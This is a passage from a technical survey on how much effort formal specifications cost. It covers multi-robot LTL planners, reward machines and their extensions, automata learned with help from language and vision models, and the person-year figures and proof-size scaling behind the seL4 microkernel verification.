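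The flat automaton for this task still has fewer nodes (12 against 20), although it has more edges (63 against 28). It has few nodes because a single robot that works through its groups in sequence can only be in a few stages of progress. There are four stages for the first pair (neither section, only furniture, only outdoor, both), three more for each later pair, and one each for packing and docking.

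Automata grow when parts of a task run side by side, as with the independent errand lists in the previous section. In another task from Luo and colleagues, three robots have separate lists of stops, and two of them also have to meet to load a large piece of furniture. The flat automaton has 387 nodes and 13,862 edges, while the hierarchy keeps the lists mostly separate and needs only 33 nodes and 45 edges. Planning took an average of 19 seconds with the hierarchy and 126 seconds with the flat version.

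### What the author has to supply

Luo and Liu wrote their hierarchical formulas by hand from the task descriptions, and they name the automatic conversion of flat formulas into hierarchical ones as an open problem. Their rules require each lower formula to appear in exactly one formula above it. Their planner assumes that each formula at the bottom splits into pieces that different robots can do independently and in any order. Two robots lifting a cupboard together would break this assumption. The planner by Luo and colleagues allows such cooperation but is not complete, so it can fail to find a plan even when one exists.

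The flat and hierarchical versions also differ slightly in meaning. Luo and colleagues point out that the clause ¬*health* U *furniture* forbids the robot from being in the health section before it has been to the furniture section. The hierarchical version is less strict and constrains only the order in which the robot completes the groups. The ordinary-language instruction is usually ambiguous between the two, so both can count as correct, but part of the difference in size and speed may come from the weaker requirement.

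Bans that apply to the whole task cause a more serious difficulty. In Luo and Liu's system, a formula at the bottom of the hierarchy constrains robots only while they are working on that formula, so a ban meant to hold everywhere has to be copied into every branch. The ban on carrying documents through public areas, for example, has to appear separately in each of the three deliveries. The hierarchical version of this errand has eleven more operators than the flat one, and the two extra copies of the ban account for eight of them. The rule that the camera stays off outside meeting rooms appears only in the formulas for taking photographs, so a robot that switched its camera on in the corridor while delivering a document would not violate the specification.

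The short planning times also depend on three search heuristics. With two robots and no heuristics, Luo and Liu's planner took 242 seconds for the bin errand and over an hour for the meeting rooms. With all three, it took 2.5 seconds for the bin errand and 10 seconds for the meeting rooms. Two of the heuristics remove connections from the search graph, so the planner is no longer guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists, or to find the shortest one. The average plan for the bin errand grew from 64 to 77 moves and actions.

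### Searching less of the product

Other planners leave the specification as it is and avoid building the whole product. Gujarathi and Saha's planner keeps only the places that matter to the task and fills in the routes between them later. For the gathering task with two robots, its reduced graph has 15 nodes and 26 edges on every grid from 9 × 9 to 40 × 40. On a 30 × 30 grid, it found a plan in one second, while the standard method took 985 seconds. Gujarathi and Saha prove that the plan is still optimal. However, a separate controller has to prevent collisions unless the formula forbids them, and planning time still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

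*A Receding Horizon Approach to Multi-Agent Planning from Local LTL Specifications* (Tůmová and Dimarogonas, 2014) gives each robot its own formula, which can include requests to other robots. In its example, the first robot needs help loading a heavy object, and the second needs the third to photograph one of its tasks. The software plans only a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It plans for robots jointly only if they depend on each other within those steps. Three robots on 144 cells have about three million joint positions, but the products in this experiment had at most a few thousand states, and fewer than a thousand whenever no robot needed another.

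A robot that looks only a few steps ahead can make a move that makes its task impossible. Tůmová and Dimarogonas handle this by lengthening the horizon and, if that fails, going back to an earlier point and treating an action as if it had not happened. This works for taking a photograph, but not for gluing two parts together. The method is certain to find a plan if the horizons are at least as long as the number of states in the largest automaton and in the largest map, but horizons that long require as much computation as planning for the whole team at once.

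Random sampling can handle far larger products. *STyLuS* (Kantaros and Zavlanos, 2018) grows a tree of product states from the starting position. The algorithm first removes automaton transitions that can never occur, then favours samples that need fewer further transitions to reach acceptance. It found plans in products with about 10⁸⁰⁰ states, whereas their earlier algorithm, which sampled uniformly, handled products with about 10¹⁰. A team of 400 robots with 100 possible places each has 10⁸⁰⁰ joint positions, so a product can be this large even when the task is simple. The algorithm visits only a tiny fraction of these states, but it still needs the complete automaton for the formula before it starts.

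In exchange, Kantaros and Zavlanos give up the guarantee of an answer within a fixed time. If a plan exists, the probability of finding it approaches one as the number of samples grows, and the best plan found approaches the optimum. If the algorithm stops without a plan, the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or the search was too short. The user also has to specify in the formula which robot goes where, while Luo and Liu's planner assigns the robots automatically.

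For large teams, *Swarm-STL* (2025) plans for the whole swarm in a reduced state space instead of for each robot, and verifies that every robot can follow the resulting waypoints. It uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities and explicit time limits. The specification states objectives for all members of a swarm, so a requirement for one robot would need separate treatment. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes the computation needed for the full product as prohibitive and instead searches a tree guided by several automata. Tumova and colleagues still list scalability among the main obstacles to using formal synthesis on real robots.

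### How open-ended are the benchmark tasks?

The tasks in these experiments use few propositions. The gathering task has five, the warehouse tasks have eight to twelve, and Tůmová and Dimarogonas's three robots have 19 between them. Luo and Liu's three office errands together use 22, counting every desk, meeting room and action once. The largest goals in BEHAVIOR, the collection of household chores, are about the same size, with up to 25 basic conditions.

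Tumova and colleagues also fix the vocabulary before planning starts. They list eight propositions for their example robot, among them *kitchen*, *epoxy* and *charger*, and call them the complete set. The labelling function then divides the floor plan into regions according to these propositions. If somebody spills water in the kitchen, the kitchen's label does not change, so no plan can take the spill into account.

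Luo and Liu also tested their planner in simulated homes, where it combined up to four chores for up to four robots and took 3 to 15 seconds on average. One chore is to move a laptop to an armchair. The room has four armchairs, so the formula lists them as *armchair1* ∨ *armchair2* ∨ *armchair3* ∨ *armchair4*. Someone would have to add a proposition for a fifth armchair before a robot could use it.

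The measurements therefore show how the automata grow as a task gets longer, not as it becomes more open-ended. The results are encouraging for a long list of loosely connected errands, since each errand adds only a few dozen nodes to a hierarchy. Exceptions that affect several errands are harder to accommodate. For example, "If a visitor needs help, interrupt whatever you are doing" applies to every branch, but each formula may appear in only one place. The person writing the specification can either copy the exception into every branch and keep the copies consistent, or merge the affected branches, which makes the automata grow again.

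## What do reward machines save, and what must still be written by hand?

The planners in the previous section compute a route from a map that shows where every move leads. Reinforcement learning works without such a map. The robot tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that lead to a high total reward. Somebody still has to specify the task, usually by writing a program that calculates the reward. A reward machine is an automaton that calculates the reward as the robot passes through the stages of the task.

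In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues simplified a definition they had introduced in 2018, and a journal published the work in 2022. They argue that a robot cannot sense reward in the world, so someone has to program the reward, and the learning software may as well have access to that program's workings.

### A reward machine for the parcel

Suppose the robot first has to collect the parcel from a post room. Its sensors show where it is and whether the warning light is on, but not whether it is carrying anything. The propositions are *l* (laboratory) and *w* (warning light) as before, plus *p* (the robot is in the post room) and *r* (it is in room 4).

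In its simple form, a reward machine has five parts: a finite set of states *U*, a starting state *u*₀, a set of terminal states *F*, a transition function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. If the machine is in state *u* and σ is the set of propositions that are true, δᵤ(*u*, σ) is the next state and δᵣ(*u*, σ) is the reward. For the parcel, *U* contains two states:

- *Fetching* is the starting state. A step with both *l* and *w* true leads to *violated*. Failing that, a step with *p* true leads to *carrying*. Every step pays 0.
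- *Carrying*: a step with both *l* and *w* true leads to *violated* and pays 0. Failing that, a step with *r* true leads to *delivered* and pays 1. Any other step changes nothing and pays 0.

*Delivered* and *violated* are terminal, so the run ends there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. This task breaks that assumption, because entering room 4 gives a reward of 1 if the robot has been to the post room and 0 if it hasn't, and the sensor readings are the same in both cases. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one estimate of future reward for each state and action, so it would have to use a single entry for two situations with different values.

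The remedy is to learn over pairs (*s*, *u*), where *s* is the state of the environment and *u* the state of the machine. The table then has one entry for entering room 4 while *fetching* and another for entering it while *carrying*. After an action *a* that leads to the pair (*s′*, *u′*) and pays *r*, the software moves the estimate *q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) part of the way towards

*r* + γ max *q*(*s′*, *u′*, *a′*)

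where the maximum is over the next actions *a′*, and γ is a discount factor, typically just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing else in the method changes. With 100 cells and two light settings, the environment has 200 states and the table covers 400 pairs. This is the same product of model and automaton that planners search, except that the robot explores it by trial and error.

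Because the software can read the machine, it can also learn more from each step. If the robot enters room 4 empty-handed, an ordinary learner learns only that this doesn't fetch a parcel. Toro Icarte and colleagues' software also works out what reward the same step would have earned in *carrying*, and learns from that too. They prove that with a table of this kind the method still converges to an optimal policy, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state. A second method learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine. It can be faster, but the result may be worse. For example, a robot sent to bring coffee to the office goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if using another one would make the whole trip shorter.

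### Reward is not the same as satisfying the formula

The learner maximizes discounted reward, which can conflict with the rule about the laboratory. Suppose the robot can cross the laboratory and deliver in 10 steps, with a 10 per cent chance that the light comes on while it is inside, or take a safe detour of 30 steps. With γ = 0.99, the short cut is worth about 0.82 and the detour about 0.75, so the optimal policy takes the short cut and breaks the rule in one run out of ten. The author can attach a penalty to the *violated* state, but must then choose its size, whereas an LTL formula contains no such numbers. A penalty of 1 is barely enough here, and a longer detour would need a larger one.

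Dropping the rewards and having the robot maximize the probability of satisfying the formula gives up a standard guarantee of learnability for many formulas. Under this guarantee, for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of trials it needs grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has this guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. "Deliver within 100 steps" meets this condition. F *d* does not, because the parcel might always arrive later, and neither does G ¬(*l* ∧ *w*).

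Their argument uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the door to room 4 has two buttons. In one building, each press of the left button has a tiny probability *p* of opening the door, and each press of the right button has the same probability of jamming it for good. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In the other building, the buttons are swapped. A robot that knew which building it was in would be certain to succeed if it kept pressing the correct button until the door opened. A robot that doesn't know has to experiment, and the probability that anything happens in *N* presses is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, 100,000 presses give a 9.5 per cent chance of learning anything. More presses would raise that chance, but the robot doesn't know *p*, which might be one in a billion. Until something happens, it can only guess which button is correct, and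 it is certain to fail if it guesses wrong.

Discounted reward avoids this problem because choosing the wrong button loses very little reward. With γ = 0.99 and *p* at one in a million, even the correct button is worth only about 0.0001, so a robot that picks the wrong one is still within a small tolerance of the optimum. The guarantee holds, but it provides almost no information about whether the parcel arrives.

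The theorem covers environments the learner knows nothing about beforehand, so it does not imply that robots fail to learn such tasks in ordinary buildings. Yang and colleagues list several ways around it: using only formulas with a fixed horizon, making assumptions about the environment, accepting a best-effort estimate that may be worthless, or changing the objective. Most of these require whoever writes the specification to decide something else, such as a deadline or a lower limit on *p*.

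### Where the machine grows, and the extensions meant to prevent it

When subtasks can be done in any order, reward machines grow as quickly as the specifications for the rooms did. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machine for bringing coffee and mail to an office needs four states before the delivery, and one for *n* items would need 2ⁿ.

Tasks that involve counting are also difficult to specify. Suppose the robot collects however many parcels are waiting and then has to deliver the same number. The machine needs a different state for each number of parcels collected, so a machine for up to ten parcels needs at least ten states just for collecting, and no finite machine works for every number. Researchers have proposed several extensions that shorten such specifications.

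**Hierarchical machines** can call one another like subroutines, so a subtask that occurs in several places needs only one description. They resemble the hierarchical formulas that Luo and Liu used for planning. Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORM* that the method for learning such machines requires each machine's level in the hierarchy to be known, and that an instruction such as "visit all the yellow checkpoints" does not break down into smaller machines. A machine also cannot call itself, even indirectly, so the hierarchy does not allow unlimited counting.

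Ardon and colleagues introduce **first-order machines**, which allow "for all" and "there is" on the transitions. "Visit all yellow checkpoints" becomes a single transition that fires once the robot has seen every yellow checkpoint since it entered the current state. The machine stays the same whether there are two yellow checkpoints or six. The robot still has to keep track of which ones it has visited, so the software adds one bit per checkpoint to the policy's input state. With n checkpoints, that gives 2ⁿ combinations, or 64 for six checkpoints. The author no longer has to write these cases down, but the learner still has to handle them. Reuse does shorten training. Ardon and colleagues took a machine and policies learned with two yellow checkpoints to grids with four and six, retrained only the policy for the yellow stage, and reached good performance much sooner than by starting from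 scratch.

Counting machines add counters to a reward machine's states. With two or more counters, they can carry out any computation. The learner's table then needs entries for every combination of counter values that can occur.

**Pushdown machines** add a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can read only the top one. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a robot that has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine puts each move on the stack as the robot goes in, then takes the moves off one by one as the robot returns, requiring the opposite of each.

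With four directions and up to 20 moves, the stack can have about 1.5 trillion different contents, and a policy that depends on the whole stack has to distinguish them all. A policy that uses only the top symbol distinguishes five cases (four directions and an empty stack), which is enough in the maze because the top symbol determines the next move back. In the experiments, the learner that used only the top symbol solved mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while the one that used the full stack solved only the smallest. One of two learners with a counting machine also solved only the smallest, and the other solved none. Varricchione and colleagues attribute the counting machines' poor results partly to having to encode a path as one very large number, which took so many operations that runs hit a time limit.

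Someone has to know that the top symbol of the stack is enough. Varricchione and colleagues give a general test for this, but it requires first solving the version with the full stack, up to some maximum height. The answer is obvious without the test for a maze, but it probably wouldn't be for an untidy flat.

**Monitors with variables** save the most writing. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language that can store a value and refer to it later, as in "if the robot moves north by *y*, it must next move south by *y*". In one of the paper's tasks, a robot on a grid sees the letter A several times, then B, and then has to go to C if it saw A fewer than *M* times and to D otherwise. Plain and counting machines need a separate branch for each count up to *M*, while the specification with a variable has the same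 length for every *M*.

The difficulty here lies in learning, because the set of monitor states may be infinite, and the standard guarantee that Q-learning converges would then no longer apply. Donnelly and colleagues kept the set finite in their experiments by using small numbers. A short specification can also be wrong. The printed formula for the task with C and D, with *M* set to 3, reverses the two outcomes. It sends the robot to C after three or more As, but the description in words requires D.

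### Learning the machine from experience

If writing the machine is too much work, software can try to infer it from records of what happened and whether it earned a reward. Ardon and colleagues do this with a program that searches for a set of logical rules consistent with all the records. They give a formula for the number of candidate rules that it has to consider. With |*U*| states (here including one accepting and one rejecting state), |*P*| propositions and at most *k* alternative transitions between any two states, there are

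(|*U*| − 2)(|*U*| − 1)*k* possible transitions and (|*U*| − 2)(|*U*| − 1)*k* · 2|*P*| possible conditions on them.

For seven states, two alternatives and ten propositions, this gives 60 transitions and 1,200 conditions, or 1,260 rules in total. Doubling the number of states to 14 raises the total to 6,552. The number of rules grows only quadratically with the number of states, but a machine is a selection of rules, and each additional rule doubles the number of possible selections.

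First-order machines reduce the number of rules mainly because they need fewer states. The seven states above are enough for "visit both yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal", but a first-order machine needs only five states and one alternative, which leaves 12 possible transitions. "For all" and "there is" add four candidate conditions per colour to each transition. With six colours, the total is 540 rules instead of 1,260.

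This difference can decide whether learning succeeds. In the hardest of Ardon and colleagues' three tasks, the robot had to visit any blue checkpoint, then all yellow ones, then checkpoint 7, then the goal. Their method learned the first-order machine. The older method ran out of time without finding the correct ordinary machine, although that machine has only two more states and twice as many transitions than the first-order one. On an easier task with two yellow checkpoints, both methods succeeded. Learning ordinary reward machines from records therefore seems limited to fairly small tasks, at least with this kind of search.

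The records consist of propositions, so somebody has to supply the labelling function before any learning can start.

### Learning from a language model and an expert

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) learns automata for instructions in the video game Minecraft. These automata act as controllers and constraints and give no rewards, but obtaining them poses the same problem as obtaining reward machines. A learning algorithm proposes sequences of events, and a language model judges whether each one fits an instruction such as "sleep at night". The algorithm builds a deterministic automaton from these judgments and revises it when given a counterexample, which is a sequence that the automaton misclassifies.

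For skills such as mining diamonds, the game itself supplies the counterexamples, because an attempt visibly fails. For constraints, a person supplied them:

| Constraint | Counterexamples from the expert | States in the final automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

This takes little work, but there was only one expert, who also co-wrote the paper. The two-state automaton required half as many counterexamples as the nine-state one, but three small automata are too few to show how the number of counterexamples grows. Nobody has tested what a second expert with a different idea of "sleep at night" would do.

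Once the automata exist, software can combine them without further help. Combining the constraint "sleep at night" with the seven-state skill for mining diamonds could have produced 63 states, but only 17 were reachable. The combined controller found a diamond and obeyed the constraint in all five test runs. Agents that write ordinary program code never did both in the same run, even when they had explicit checks for the constraint. While learning to get a diamond, Chen and colleagues' system made 18 queries to a language model before the first milestone, compared with 4 for one of the code-writing agents. By the end, it had made 37 queries and the agent had made 75.

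Much of the manual work in this system comes before the first instruction. The vocabulary contains 1,429 symbols (16 actions, 9 kinds of event and 1,404 objects), each linked to something the game can report or do. The language model can choose from these symbols but cannot create new ones. If a task requires three cobblestones and no symbol means "has three cobblestones", the automaton can't express that requirement. It is worse if the symbol exists but the model fails to select it. The system may then learn an automaton that lacks part of the instruction, run it, detect no error and stop. Chen and colleagues warn that such omissions can go unnoticed, but they did not measure how often this happens.

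Software can read a game's state exactly, but a robot with a camera has to infer from images whether it is night or whether a drawer is open.

### A machine from a sentence, labels from a camera

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) use a language model to turn an instruction into propositions and a reward machine, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, as the labelling function. According to Parac and Ardon, earlier systems needed more input. In ARM-FM, a model writes the labelling function from the environment's source code, and another system learns it from examples labelled by hand.

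The twelve test tasks come from three simulated environments: a grid with coloured shapes, a robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube, and a room with boxes and balls seen from the robot's viewpoint. Each environment has five propositions. The machines are small. One of the largest, for a task in which the robot must visit all six objects, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green, needs ten states (three for each colour and one for completion), plus an eleventh for rejecting a wrong order.

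Writing the machine was the easier job. Over ten attempts per task, the language model's own propositions always covered what the tasks required, and 114 of the 120 machines it built from them were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, for instance because two transitions could fire at once. These results depend on prompting the model to split each task into independent parts, which software then combines. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 were correct, even with the expert's propositions. It failed all ten times on three of the four robot-arm tasks, which, like opening the drawer and the window, can be completed in several orders. Any-order tasks make automata large, and evidently they also make it hard for a model to write the whole machine correctly.

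The learned policies succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of runs on the grid, 53 to 98 per cent with the robot arm and 56 to 93 per cent in the room. Methods that asked the vision model to judge the whole task did much worse. When the task was to put the cube into the drawer and open the window, the best of them succeeded in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 73 per cent for the reward machine. However, Parac and Ardon trained all these policies with machines and propositions written by experts, so the success rates do not measure the whole process of turning a sentence into behaviour.

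The vision model's labels were right 99 per cent of the time about whether the cube was in the drawer, 75 per cent about whether the drawer was open and 59 per cent about whether the window was fully open. Since the window was fully open in only 36 per cent of the images, a labelling function that always answered "no" would have been right 64 per cent of the time.

### What labelling errors do to the policy

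A wrong label can push the machine into a state that does not match what has happened, and the machine may never recover. If a robot mistakes the copy room for the post room, the machine moves to *carrying* and the robot goes to room 4 with nothing, predicting a reward. Such errors are more likely in longer tasks. With five propositions and a 2 per cent error rate for each, almost 10 per cent of steps and about 95 per cent of 30-step runs contain at least one wrong label, although many of these errors do not affect the machine.

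Parac and Ardon measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping correct ones at random in the task with six objects. They handle wrong labels by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one state, and by using background knowledge. For example, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is probably a mistake.

| Labels flipped | Runs in which the machine enters a wrong state, if it trusts every label | Success when trusting every label | Success with probabilities |
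|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

Even with the remedy, a labelling function that is right 95 per cent of the time reduces the number of successes by about half, though that accuracy would count as good in many applications.

With the vision model's real labels instead of perfect ones, the robot arm's success rate fell on some tasks but not others. The arm opened the drawer and the window in 98 per cent of runs with either set of labels, even though the vision model labelled the window poorly. Closing and locking both succeeded in 53 per cent of runs, against 97 per cent with perfect labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92 per cent with the same faulty labels, but did worse than the first on both tasks that involved the cube. Label accuracy alone therefore does not predict how well a policy will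 work.

The remedy also requires someone to estimate how often the labelling function wrongly reports each proposition and how often it misses it. Parac and Ardon estimated these rates from runs with known correct labels. Using half the true error rate did no harm, but using twice the true rate at 5 per cent noise reduced success from 52 per cent to zero.

For the robot arm, the vision model took about 70 hours on a graphics processor to label the images, while training one policy took three or four hours. The labels can be reused for every task with the same propositions, so a new instruction requires more labelling only if it adds a proposition. Each new proposition needs its own pass over the images and its own error rates.

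Someone must also write a question in ordinary language for each proposition and decide what the proposition means. The window question states that a partially open window does not count, and that the handle must have slid all the way down, near the buttons. The prompt also describes the scene, including what the locks look like and where the cube must be if the camera cannot see it. A person wrote all this for an environment with one drawer, one window and one cube.

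## How much labour did specifications take in industrial verification?

Research on robots and reward machines rarely records how many hours people spent on a specification. Software verification has better records, and the most detailed are for seL4, a microkernel developed in Sydney. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. It keeps programs apart, passes messages between them and controls which memory each program may use. In July 2009, the seL4 team completed a proof of functional correctness for the kernel's about 8,500 lines of C code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) breaks down the labour involved.

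The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team translated it automatically from a working prototype in the programming language Haskell. The third description is the C code. One stage of the proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and another shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. People wrote the proofs, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

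| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including the kernel's design | 2 person-years |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 3 person-months |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 person-years |
| Proof from executable specification to C code | 3 person-years |
| Proof tools, libraries and frameworks | 9 person-years |

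These figures are rough estimates, because the team began counting hours by the week only for later work. By these estimates, the two specifications took seven months, or about 3 per cent of the 20.5 person-years spent on specification and proof. That share understates the work behind the executable specification, which took only three months because the Haskell prototype already existed. The two years spent on the prototype also included designing the kernel, so nobody can say how much of that time to count as specification.

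### After the first draft

The team kept changing the abstract specification after the four months it took to write. The proof from abstract to executable specification required about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of the changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Slides from NICTA (2010), the research organisation behind seL4, report about 150 bugs in the specification. The abstract specification has about 4,900 lines, so the 300 changes amount to roughly one for every 16 lines.

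Some of the bugs were subtle, such as a side effect in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant (a condition that must hold before and after every operation). But a surprisingly large share were typing errors, even though the team had already tested the executable specification fairly well. The proof about the C code then led to another 78 changes in the specifications, 34 of which added limits that users of the kernel needed to know, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers.

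Producing a specification that agrees with a working kernel therefore takes closer to the eight person-years of the first proof than to the four months of writing. Even this proof can only find disagreements between two descriptions. If the abstract specification and the prototype contain the same misunderstanding, the proof still succeeds. Klein, Andronick and colleagues accept in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that functional correctness does not show that the specified behaviour is the intended one.

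The team responded by proving short, recognisable properties of the abstract specification. Proving integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. Proving confidentiality, which means that no program can read or infer another's data without permission, took 40.7 person-months, of which 18.5 went into rewriting the abstract specification and repairing the existing proofs. The specification had left some choices open, so a kernel could satisfy it while choosing between permitted outcomes according to another program's secrets. Removing those choices took more than four times as much labour as writing the original draft.

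### How specification, code, proof and effort grow together

For each function that the seL4 kernel offers to programs, the team also compared the length of the specification with the length of the C code that implements it. Specification length rose almost linearly with code length, with correlations of 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95 for the executable one. This result comes from a single system, but it suggests that a specification of complete behaviour does not get shorter relative to the code as functions get larger.

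The team also counted the functions described in the user manual, using a standard method for measuring software size, but this count predicted specification length much less well. Its correlation was 0.31 with the length of the abstract specification and 0.15 with that of the executable one, and neither correlation was statistically significant. A manager with only the ordinary-language description of a system would have learned little from it about how long the formal version would be.

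*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples et al., 2014) found that proof effort grew in proportion to proof length in nine projects connected with seL4. A straight line accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in effort between projects, and another accounts for 93 per cent of the variation between 24 contributions by individuals. The two lines have quite different slopes, so a rate measured on one kind of work does not apply to the other.

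*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved. The study analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other software projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The relation held in every project.

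*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) defines the size of a statement as the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions those depend on. The size of a proof is its number of lines plus the lines of every lemma it relies on within the same project.

A statement's measured size can include definitions that don't matter to its proof. For example, "*C* or not *C*" is true whatever *C* means, but if *C* is the whole kernel specification, the count includes every definition in it. Matichuk therefore also calculated an "idealised" size, which leaves out definitions the proof never uses. The table shows how much of the variation in proof length a quadratic curve accounts for with each measure, where 1 is a perfect fit.

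| Proofs | Fit with raw size | Fit with idealised size |
|---|---|---|
| seL4: invariants | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| seL4: abstract to executable specification | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| seL4: access control | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| seL4: information flow | 0.154 | 0.730 |
| Java-like language with threads | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| Solver for logical formulas | 0.798 | 0.802 |

The idealised measure fits the information-flow proofs better than raw size does, because a cluster of their lemmas mentioned the entire abstract specification but stated something general. But nobody can calculate the idealised size until the proof is finished, so a project manager can forecast effort only from the raw size, which fits less well.

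### What happens when a specification doubles

For the seL4 invariants, the fitted curve is

lines of proof = 0.04325*x*² − 4.399*x* + 100.4

where *x* is the idealised size. A statement that needs 450 definitions takes about 6,900 lines of proof, and one that needs 900 takes about 31,200, or 4.5 times as many. If effort is proportional to length, the larger statement also takes about 4.5 times as much work.

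Matichuk gives an informal reason for the square. If a team has to show that *n* properties hold across *k* lines of code, and each line could affect each property, there are *n* × *k* combinations to check. A system with twice as many features tends to have twice as much code and twice as many properties, so it has four times as many combinations. On this reasoning, a kernel ten times the size of seL4 would need a hundred times as much proof, or 1,100 person-years instead of the 11 spent on seL4's kernel-specific proofs.

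Nobody has tested such an extrapolation, and there are good reasons not to treat the quadratic relationship as a law. The curves differ greatly between projects, and in the access-control proofs a statement of size 900 takes only about 4,100 lines. The 15,018 data points are not independent, because the proof of a large lemma includes the proofs of the smaller ones beneath it. The steps linking specification to effort also measure specifications differently, since the comparison with code counts lines of specification while the comparison with proofs counts the definitions behind a lemma. Klein and colleagues name this mismatch as one obstacle to a predictive model.

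*Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports a later study of about 200 proof collections, which found a good quadratic fit in only about 50. Software verification was the best represented subject among the best fits, so the pattern may hold for software but not for proofs in general. There are extreme exceptions in both directions. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. Matichuk's opposite example is a program that returns immediately and so never runs its 100,000 lines of complicated code.

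The figures also describe proofs that people wrote by hand, before language models could take over part of that work.

### Comparing seL4 with other systems

*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by microkerneldude from the seL4 side, criticises comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code. Its example is a sorting function whose specification says only that the output is a list of whole numbers, as long as the input and in increasing order. A function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If the specification also requires every number in the output to occur in the input, the function can still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also say that each number occurs equally often in both lists, a condition that microkerneldude declines to write out even semi-formally for fear of getting it wrong. Each addition makes the proof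 longer while the code stays the same.

The post gives sizes for six verified systems, two of them anonymous. The table shows them in thousands of lines.

| System | Main proof method | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | by hand | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS | by hand | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM | by hand | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad | automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |
| Anonymous system 1 | automatic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 |
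| Anonymous system 2 | automatic | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 |

In four of the six systems, the specification is about half as long as the code, and in the smallest it is longer than the code. If proof length grew with the square of specification length, scaling from seL4 would give about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, close to the actual 24,000, but only about 13,000 for CertiKOS, which has 95,000. Six systems are too few to establish whether proof length grows this way, and lines in different specification languages are not equivalent.

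If proof effort does grow with the square of a specification's size, dividing the specification into four equal, independent parts would reduce the proof to a quarter, before adding the work of specifying the connections and proving that the parts work together. Robot planners get the same saving from errands that don't interfere with each other. In microkerneldude's view, seL4 could not benefit much, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. Microkernel designers have already moved the easily separable parts of an operating system out of the kernel.

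### The cost of changing a verified system

The connections inside seL4 also determine what a change costs. Klein and colleagues describe four kinds:

| Change | Design and programming | Proving the kernel correct again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that bundles existing calls | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
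| Reply capabilities | not reported | about 1 person-year |

The third change altered about 12 per cent of the Haskell code and added another 37 per cent. Reply capabilities affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took roughly five times as much proof work per line.

A capability is an unforgeable token that lets a program use something, such as a piece of memory. A reply capability lets the receiver of a message answer it once. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it as soon as the receiver uses it. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this. The team now had to prove that those conditions held on many new paths through the code. On some paths the conditions didn't hold, so the team had to prove special cases separately or change the invariants,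 and they had to prove each changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

The labour required depended on how many existing statements the change affected, as with an exception that applies to every household errand. An estimate based on the number of changed lines would have been badly wrong.

Verification also removes one common kind of maintenance, because Klein and colleagues have had no implementation bugs to fix in the verified code. But the proof they must maintain keeps growing. It was 480,000 lines in 2014, including specifications, and the undated slides *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* report a million lines, now covering three processor architectures.

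### Specifying only the design

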